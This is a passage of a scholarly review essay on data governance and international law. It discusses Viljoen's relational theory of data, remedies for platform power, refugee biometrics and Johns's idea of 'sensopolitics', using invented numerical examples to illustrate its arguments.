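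The books and articles on race in Johns's list focus on who is harmed. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble reported that Google searches for "black girls" had returned pornography among the top results, and blamed a commercial ranking system that people assumed was neutral. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) calls such systems the "New Jim Code" because they reproduce old inequalities while looking more objective than the people they replace. Tressie McMillan Cottom (2020) adds that platforms can harm people by including them on bad terms as well as by excluding them.

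These accounts disagree most clearly about what is new. Zuboff describes a new kind of capitalism that threatens everyone's autonomy, while Benjamin and McMillan Cottom describe an old racial order working through new tools, with harms that were never evenly spread. This difference affects what reform can achieve, because a search engine that gave up all behavioral manipulation could still return degrading results about Black women, and so could five search engines in healthy competition. Changing trade secret law would let outsiders inspect the ranking but would not by itself change the results.

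### Why one person's consent does not protect another

Privacy law mostly asks whether a person agreed to the use of data about them. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that this misses how companies use data. They use it to learn how people with certain features tend to behave, then apply what they learn to everyone who shares those features. Data therefore creates "horizontal" relations between a person and others who resemble them, as well as a "vertical" relation between that person and the company that collects it, and consent covers only the vertical one.

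At the ADM+S seminar she gave the example of an employer who wants to know which workers are pregnant. Here is an invented version with numbers. A company trains a model on 10,000 women who agreed to share their browsing histories and their records from a fertility app. Of these women, 400 are pregnant. A certain browsing pattern appears in 320 of the 400, and in 192 of the 9,600 who are not pregnant. Among women with the pattern, the share who are pregnant is

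320 / (320 + 192) = 62.5 per cent.

Anna has never used the app. Her employer buys the model and finds the pattern in her browsing at work, which raises the estimated chance that she is pregnant from 4 to 62.5 per cent. The estimate relies on data from women who all consented, but nobody asked Anna. If half of the 10,000 women had refused, and they were much like the others, the company would still expect to find the pattern in 160 pregnant women and 96 others, which gives the same 62.5 per cent. The standard error would rise only from about 2 percentage points to about 3.

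One objection to this is that the employer still needs Anna's browsing history. A strict consent rule for browsing data would help her, but only if she knew that innocent-looking searches could reveal her pregnancy. Refusing can also suggest that she is pregnant, if most women who aren't pregnant agree to share. A law against dismissing pregnant workers protects her however the employer found out, if she can prove why she lost her job.

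Viljoen and Johns use the word "population" differently, so Viljoen's view that a "population-level" interest is at stake here is compatible with Johns's claim that attention is moving away from populations "as such". Viljoen's population is whoever shares a predictive feature, such as a browsing pattern, and its membership can change when someone retrains the model. This is much closer to a digital aggregate than to the people a census counts.

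### What each remedy would change

Existing privacy laws give people rights over their own data, and they have had plenty of time to work. In *The Surveillance Business*, Lucas describes how, after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian law, organizations everywhere adjusted their newsletter sign-ups while the largest data companies carried on as before. Viljoen's argument gives a reason to think that stronger versions of the same rights would also disappoint.

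She is equally doubtful about making data property that people could sell, the subject of her essay on Johns's list, "Data as Property?" (2020). At the seminar she compared the idea to an orchard owner's wish that neighbors would stop stealing apples, or at least pay for them. Paying the 10,000 women in the example would be fairer to them, but it would do nothing for Anna and might persuade more women to sell their data.

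Antitrust law could change who owns platforms and how they may compete. In "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" (2017), Lina Khan argued that American courts pay too much attention to short-term consumer prices, and so can miss a company that accepts losses to grow, then uses what it learns about the merchants on its marketplace to compete with them. She proposed either setting stricter limits on below-cost pricing and on a platform's other businesses, or accepting the platform's dominance and regulating it like a railroad or a utility. In "Antitrust and Platform Monopoly" (2021), Herbert Hovenkamp replied that most platforms are not natural monopolies and that breaking them up often destroys what users value, since a network is worth more when more people are on it. He preferred case-by-case enforcement, with remedies such as requiring platforms to work with rivals' services or share information.

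Two rulings in 2025 were closer to Hovenkamp's position than to Khan's. In September Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, declined to make it sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. In November Judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, in a case the commission had refiled when Khan was its chair. Data sharing may well improve competition in search, but it also lets more companies learn from what people do. In *Data is Infrastructure*, Bietti welcomes competition regulators' current interest in data but finds their view too narrow, because they treat data as an input that some companies have more of and overlook its collective functions.

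Public-utility rules would leave a dominant company in place but give it public duties. Rahman, in *Regulating Informational Infrastructure*, describes Google, Facebook and Amazon as core infrastructure of the economy and the public sphere. Utility law has traditionally required such businesses to serve everyone on fair terms and at reasonable prices. Cohen supports much of this but points out that utility law says little about inputs. An electricity company can serve every household fairly while burning coal, and it took separate environmental laws to limit the pollution. Similarly, a platform could offer equal access to services that depend on intrusive data collection. Rahman and Zephyr Teachout have also proposed a ban on behavioral advertising. Cohen likes the idea but says companies could still collect the data and train AI models on it.

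Cohen's own proposals therefore start with the data. She wants companies to disclose how they assemble large data sets, and she wants regulators to keep certain kinds of data out of AI training, including records of what holds users' attention, much as they remove hazardous chemicals from supply chains. Voluntary disclosure has had limited success. Some companies use parts of "Datasheets for Datasets", a template that researchers designed for documenting training data, but Cohen doubts that this will suffice without enforcement, given how badly private gatekeepers performed in financial markets. Requirements to license copyrighted material are already producing workarounds. The weakness of her plan is its size, since it needs regulators with new powers and skills and, in the United States, would have to survive free-speech challenges, which she deliberately sets aside.

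Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence (2019) would keep individual data rights but let people pool them in trusts. A trustee with a legal duty of loyalty would bargain for the members, who could choose among trusts with different aims. This would correct some of the imbalance between one user and a very large company. The Uber audit was not a trust, but it suggests how pooling can help. By combining their records, 258 drivers could see that inequality among them had grown, though they still had no power to change the pricing. A trust also answers only to its members, so if half the women in the example joined one and it refused to deal with the employer, Anna would be no better off.

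Dennis Hirsch (2020) argues that consent can't be the main protection because people can't judge what an algorithm will infer from harmless-looking facts. He wants the law to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of predictive analytics instead. In the United States, he would have the Federal Trade Commission do this under its existing power to stop unfair business practices. A rule against predicting pregnancy to make employment decisions would cover Anna, whoever supplied the training data. Of the remedies Johns lists, Hirsch's addresses Anna's problem most directly. Its weakness is that a few commissioners would decide what counts as unfair, and a later commission could decide otherwise.

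Viljoen would give that decision to democratic institutions, which would weigh the interests of everyone whom the data affects. She also wants them to permit useful data collection that individual vetoes might block, which matters for purposes such as disaster relief. But people disagree about these interests, and a majority could approve a use that harms a minority, so she asks how to give some minority interests special weight. The US census suggests that democratic control would not end such disputes. Elected governments have run it since the country's founding, and the Knight Institute recounts how Americans have fought bitterly over whom to count, how hard to look for people whom the census tends to miss, and who may use the results.

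## Does the argument hold for international governance?

Viljoen's remedy needs democratic institutions, which international organizations mostly lack. Refugees do not elect the officials of the UN refugee agency, and the agency's legal immunity makes it very hard to sue in a national court. If Johns is right about such bodies, the people affected have even fewer protections than a welfare claimant in Ontario. The abstract of *Governance by Data* mentions international organizations alongside states but proposes no research agenda. Johns pursues the argument in other work from before and after 2021.

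### Detection and legal authority

Johns wrote about automated detection at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the UN refugee agency in "Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law" (2017). Her title adapts the French philosopher Jacques Rancière's phrase "distribution of the sensible", which refers to the unspoken arrangement of what people in a society can see, hear and talk about.

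International lawyers usually study treaties, rulings and resolutions, but detection comes before any lawyer considers whether a state broke a rule. States with safeguards agreements declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose staff compare the declarations with inspection findings, satellite images and public sources. If software picks out one site from thousands of images, it affects what inspectors ask about.

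Johns calls this approach "infra-legal" in *Digital Humanitarianism* (Ravn and Johns, 2024), an interview with the media scholar Louis Ravn. She follows legal norms as they move from courts and treaties into technical formats, and often back again. Her interest began with dams in the Mekong River basin. People there found it hard to bring legal claims or argue politically about dispossession, so they fought over financial terms and scientific models of sediment and fish migration. A model's assumption about how many fish get past a dam can matter as much as a court's finding about who will lose their livelihood.

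The *American Journal of International Law* held a symposium on the 2017 article. In his reply, *Taking on the Technicalities of International Law*, Gavin Sullivan (2017) credited Johns with showing how big data and algorithmic decisions are changing international authority. He also connected her work to the "increasing deformalization of international law", the shift of authority from binding rules to everyday practice. He conceded that some readers would think such mundane practices reveal little.

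Those readers have a point, because IAEA staff can flag a site but only the agency's Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council. Automated detection may change what the board discusses but not who decides. Sullivan later edited a book with Johns, so his reply is better evidence of how sympathetic lawyers read her than of whether she is right.

### Refugees' bodies and records

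The refugee agency also collects data that is far more personal than satellite images. In 2002 it began scanning the irises of Afghans returning from Pakistan, to catch people who claimed the return grant twice. Katja Lindskov Jacobsen's "On Humanitarian Refugee Biometrics and New Forms of Intervention" (2017), which Johns cites, describes such systems as "intervention", a word that international lawyers normally use for one state's interference in another. The word seems apt, since the record comes from a person's body and can end up with governments that the person never dealt with.

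To find out whether a newcomer is already registered, the software has to compare one iris with every iris on file. Let q be the chance that it wrongly matches two strangers, and N the number of records. The chance of at least one false match is then

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is one in a million and N is 200,000, both invented figures, the chance that the software wrongly matches a person with at least one other is about 18 per cent. A stricter setting would lower that chance but miss more people who really did register twice. Anyone wrongly matched must persuade an official that the software is mistaken, perhaps while short of money for food.

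Accurate records can do harm too. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and shared it with the Bangladeshi government. Bangladesh then sent at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled, so that officials there could check who might return. Refugees told Human Rights Watch that they thought they were registering to get aid. The agency replied that staff had asked separately for permission to share the data.

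Martina Tazzioli's "Extract, Datafy and Disrupt" (2020), another work on Johns's list, places refugees between "data abundance and data disregard". Authorities can hold a person's fingerprints and still not answer that person's calls. For several years, people on the Greek mainland had to book their asylum appointments over Skype, in short weekly slots for each language, and many could not get through.

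These cases fit only part of Johns's 2021 argument. The refugees had little choice about handing over their data, as she would expect. But a biometric register ties each record to one person's body, so it is more like passport records than a flow of tweets. The danger for refugees on the register is that officials will identify them, rightly or wrongly, whereas people missing from a disaster map may get no help because officials don't know they are there.

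### Governing the aggregate

Johns developed the 2021 thesis most fully in her book *#Help: Digital Humanitarianism and the Remaking of International Order* (2023). She uses "digital humanitarianism" as an umbrella term for changes in who does humanitarian work and how, when and where they do it. Technology companies have moved into the field, and aid agencies have set up innovation units that employ data scientists. Agency staff use automated tools to support decisions, increasingly want information in near real time, and depend on data centers, satellites and undersea cables.

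Johns studies international governance through interfaces, such as websites and apps. She chose them, as Ravn and Johns discuss, because readers can examine an interface themselves without a leak or an insider's help. That is useful for public criticism, but readers can see only what the designers offer, not how a relief coordinator uses it. Johns also interviewed many data scientists, but they may not know how it is used either. By contrast, Brayne learned how Los Angeles police used their software partly by riding in their cars.

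The main example in the chapter on populations in *#Help* is MIND (Managing Information in Natural Disaster), Pulse Lab Jakarta's disaster platform. Wendy Wong's 2024 review of the book explains that MIND's mixture of sources hides problems with the data. Companies collected much of it for purposes unrelated to disasters, on terms that the interface doesn't show. Only some people tweet, and news sites can repeat a falsehood while a story is developing. A survey would sample people and ask about their situation, but a search record shows only that someone typed a question.

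Johns argues that tools like this change what officials govern. In the interview she describes "a kind of mezzanine" between officials and the population, where the data aggregate becomes what officials manage. She summarizes the activity there as "data upon data upon data".

Suppose, as an invented example, that a flood leaves 20,000 people in district A and 30,000 in district B needing help. In A, 5 per cent of them post about it, producing 1,000 posts, while in B only 1 per cent do, producing 300. A map of posts makes A look more than three times as needy, though B has 50 per cent more people in need. Staff then persuade more people in B to post, raising the rate to 3 per cent and the count to 900. The map is now much better, but nobody in B has received any water. The work on the map was worth doing if trucks follow, but if staff just move on to the next gap in the data, they have managed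 only the aggregate.

Johns thinks the second outcome is common. According to Wong's summary of the chapter on emergencies, attention to data often leads to paralysis, because people work on improving the data rather than conditions on the ground. Johns makes a similar point in the chapter on maps about the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team and the Missing Maps Project, which get volunteers and local residents to map places that existing maps leave out. The volunteers find people whom officials had missed. But they may come to see mapping as the relief itself, and people who are suffering hardship have to do some of the work of recording it.

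Johns calls this kind of politics "sensopolitics". Foucault summed up biopolitics as the power to "make live and let die". Johns's counterpart is "make perceive and let pass", meaning that people are made to perceive things but encouraged to let them go by relatively unnoticed. For example, an official might see a village turn red on a dashboard to mark an emergency, then watch the next update replace it, without anything on the screen requiring a response.

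Johns extends the argument to states through the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which international lawyers use as a checklist for statehood. A state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. The mezzanine complicates the requirement of a permanent population. Johns also says digital data gives territory a "pixelated" quality. For example, analysts who use phone records to track movement after a disaster may join areas on both sides of a border simply because they have data for both. She does not think borders are disappearing, and says states are in some ways more preoccupied than ever with securing them.

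Johns also writes of a "standard of datafication" by which others judge states. The phrase recalls the nineteenth-century "standard of civilization", which European lawyers used to decide which countries deserved full legal standing. Under the newer standard, a government with an impressive dashboard and empty clinics might be rated above one with working clinics and poor data. The idea seems more persuasive as an account of how donors and agencies form opinions than as a claim about law, because the Montevideo criteria for statehood don't mention data and a state that stopped publishing figures would still be one.

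### How complete is the break?

Wong, a political scientist, admires the book's ambition. She calls the chapter on populations perhaps its most insightful and also its most overstated. She argues that Johns separates data from people too sharply. Analysts break people down into data and then use the data to regroup them, and the new groups affect what happens to the people in them. The Rohingya records support her point, since a list in a database could affect whether a family had to go back to Myanmar.

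She also finds too little evidence for the claim. Most of it comes from MIND, and the existence of one platform doesn't show that aid workers have given up work on the ground. The Jakarta laboratory's record supports her, because its partners often failed to maintain its prototypes. She also complains that Johns never clearly defines sensopolitics, so readers have to work out that it means something more superficial and further from the ground than managing a population.

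Johns answers part of this in the April 2024 interview. She calls the digital turn "a very patchy phenomenon" that isn't under way everywhere or for everyone. She says that Foucault's analysis "remains tremendously powerful", that she isn't trying to displace it, and that digital aggregates are distinct from populations but related to them. So she doesn't hold that data already dominates humanitarian work, and Wong's objection to that view no longer applies.

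New techniques may plausibly coexist unevenly with the old ones, but this concession narrows the argument. The 2021 abstract describes a larger change, in which data redirects officials' attention away from populations.

The interview does less to answer the other objections. Phone records add a second kind of example, but Johns still doesn't indicate how often agencies act on an aggregate when they could have used a survey. Her explanation clarifies the term "sensopolitics" but gives no way to recognize a case of it. Officials who look at a cholera map and then chlorinate the wells are using a newer instrument to do what Foucault described. To show that sensopolitics is different, Johns would need cases in which officials looked at the data instead of acting, and a comparison with the many paper reports that officials have also read and ignored.

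Aradau and Tazzioli (2019) had already suggested a simpler solution, which is to keep Foucault's term "biopolitics" and widen it. In *Biopolitics Multiple*, they argue that authorities govern migration with several biopolitical techniques, some of which neither foster life nor make people die, including two they call extraction and subtraction. With this wider term, nobody has to decide where biopolitics stops and sensopolitics begins. But a concept that covers so many techniques may no longer explain much about any one of them.

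Wong also suggests that digital tools spread through aid work partly because major UN agencies and groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières acted as "brokers", the term social network researchers use for those who connect groups that otherwise have little contact. This could be tested, because if she is right, a tool's success would depend more on who adopted it first than on how its interface looks. Her objection to the chapter on states is weaker. Johns argues there that data lets states govern with less contact between them, and Wong replies that data is always relational, because a figure means something only in comparison with other figures. But an analyst can compare two countries' figures even if their governments have no contact.

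Other critics think the change has gone further than Johns now says. Lubin and Tang (2025), in *Data Injustice in Global Justice*, write that data-driven governance "has become the norm" across international institutions, and that humanitarian agencies and tribunals are turning into "data hubs and information clearinghouses". They point to the UN Secretary-General's 2020 data strategy and to International Criminal Court prosecutors' stated aim in 2023 of holding the "widest range of digital evidence globally". These documents are good evidence of what leaders want, but staff in a camp may still keep lists on paper after the UN adopts a data strategy. War crimes prosecutors also collect evidence to prove what particular people did, which is very different from managing an aggregate.

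### Borders, asylum and AI

*Global Governance by Data*, the volume that Johns edited with Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche, extends the argument well beyond aid. Its contributors met in Edinburgh in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and expected to publish in 2023, according to UNSW Allens Hub's *Workshop at Edinburgh University leads to upcoming publication*. Cambridge University Press later scheduled the open-access book for July 2026, and a bookseller's listing then gave the end of September.

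The publisher's description of *Global Governance by Data* puts AI first, presenting AI and algorithmic governance as "rapidly altering how global problems are known and governed" in fields that include labor, migration, the environment and war. It also links them to new forms of inequality and violence. The tone has changed since 2021, when Johns wrote of "nascent" technologies and mostly described them. The subject has also widened. Alongside chapters by Cohen on infrastructure, Goldenfein on the human in the loop and Yeung on prediction tools, the book includes one on the Argo floats, which drift through the oceans measuring temperature and salinity. An ocean has no population in Foucault's sense, so data could support governance here without recording any people.

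Borders and asylum get the most attention, in chapters by Jennifer Raso, by Claudia Aradau, and by Tazzioli with Ana Valdivia. Aradau writes about digital surveillance and platform power in asylum. In a talk on the same subject at the University of Oxford, she gave the example of XX, an Iranian man of Kurdish ethnicity who appealed against deportation from the UK. He argued that his Facebook posts would put him in danger if he returned. Aradau said British judges had often assumed that people like him could simply delete their accounts. In 2022 the Upper Tribunal held in his case that closing an account in time removes the risk unless Iranian officials were already monitoring it.

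Aradau (2023) studied an archive of British asylum and immigration appeals. She found that digital surveillance can help people claim their rights, because they have a stronger case for protection if a hostile government is watching them. The claim then depends on what a platform company lets governments see and what it keeps after a user deletes a post, and neither the applicant nor the judge controls this. The study is good evidence that platforms matter to state decisions, but weaker evidence for Johns's account of digital aggregates, because the tribunal still has to rule on one named applicant and what he posted.

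Tazzioli gives a reason not to attribute too much to technology. In *If the border is not a downstream of technology* (2024), she describes how new laws, geopolitics and the number of applicants change which nationalities European authorities favor or stigmatize. Authorities treated Syrians as the model of the genuine refugee from 2015 only until the EU's agreement with Turkey in March 2016. A program trained on decisions from 2015 would have reproduced a preference that politicians were about to abandon, and replacing the program would not have changed the politics.

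E. Tendayi Achiume, a former UN special rapporteur on racism, wrote the epilogue, "Maybe it's not what, but how we see and with whom". In an earlier essay, *Digital Racial Borders*, she used other scholars' term "digital borders" for borders that increasingly rely on machine learning, big data and predictive analytics. She placed them in a longer history of racial exclusion, including colonial efforts to confine non-white people to particular territories. On that view, a more accurate system could do more harm by enforcing an unjust rule more thoroughly.

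The contributors and editors disagree about the remedy. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche are wary of asking for more transparency and inclusion, and look for new kinds of collective life in the uncertainties of algorithmic calculation. It is hard to see how this would help XX. An applicant facing deportation needs to know which evidence counted against him, and needs an official who has to answer when he disputes it.
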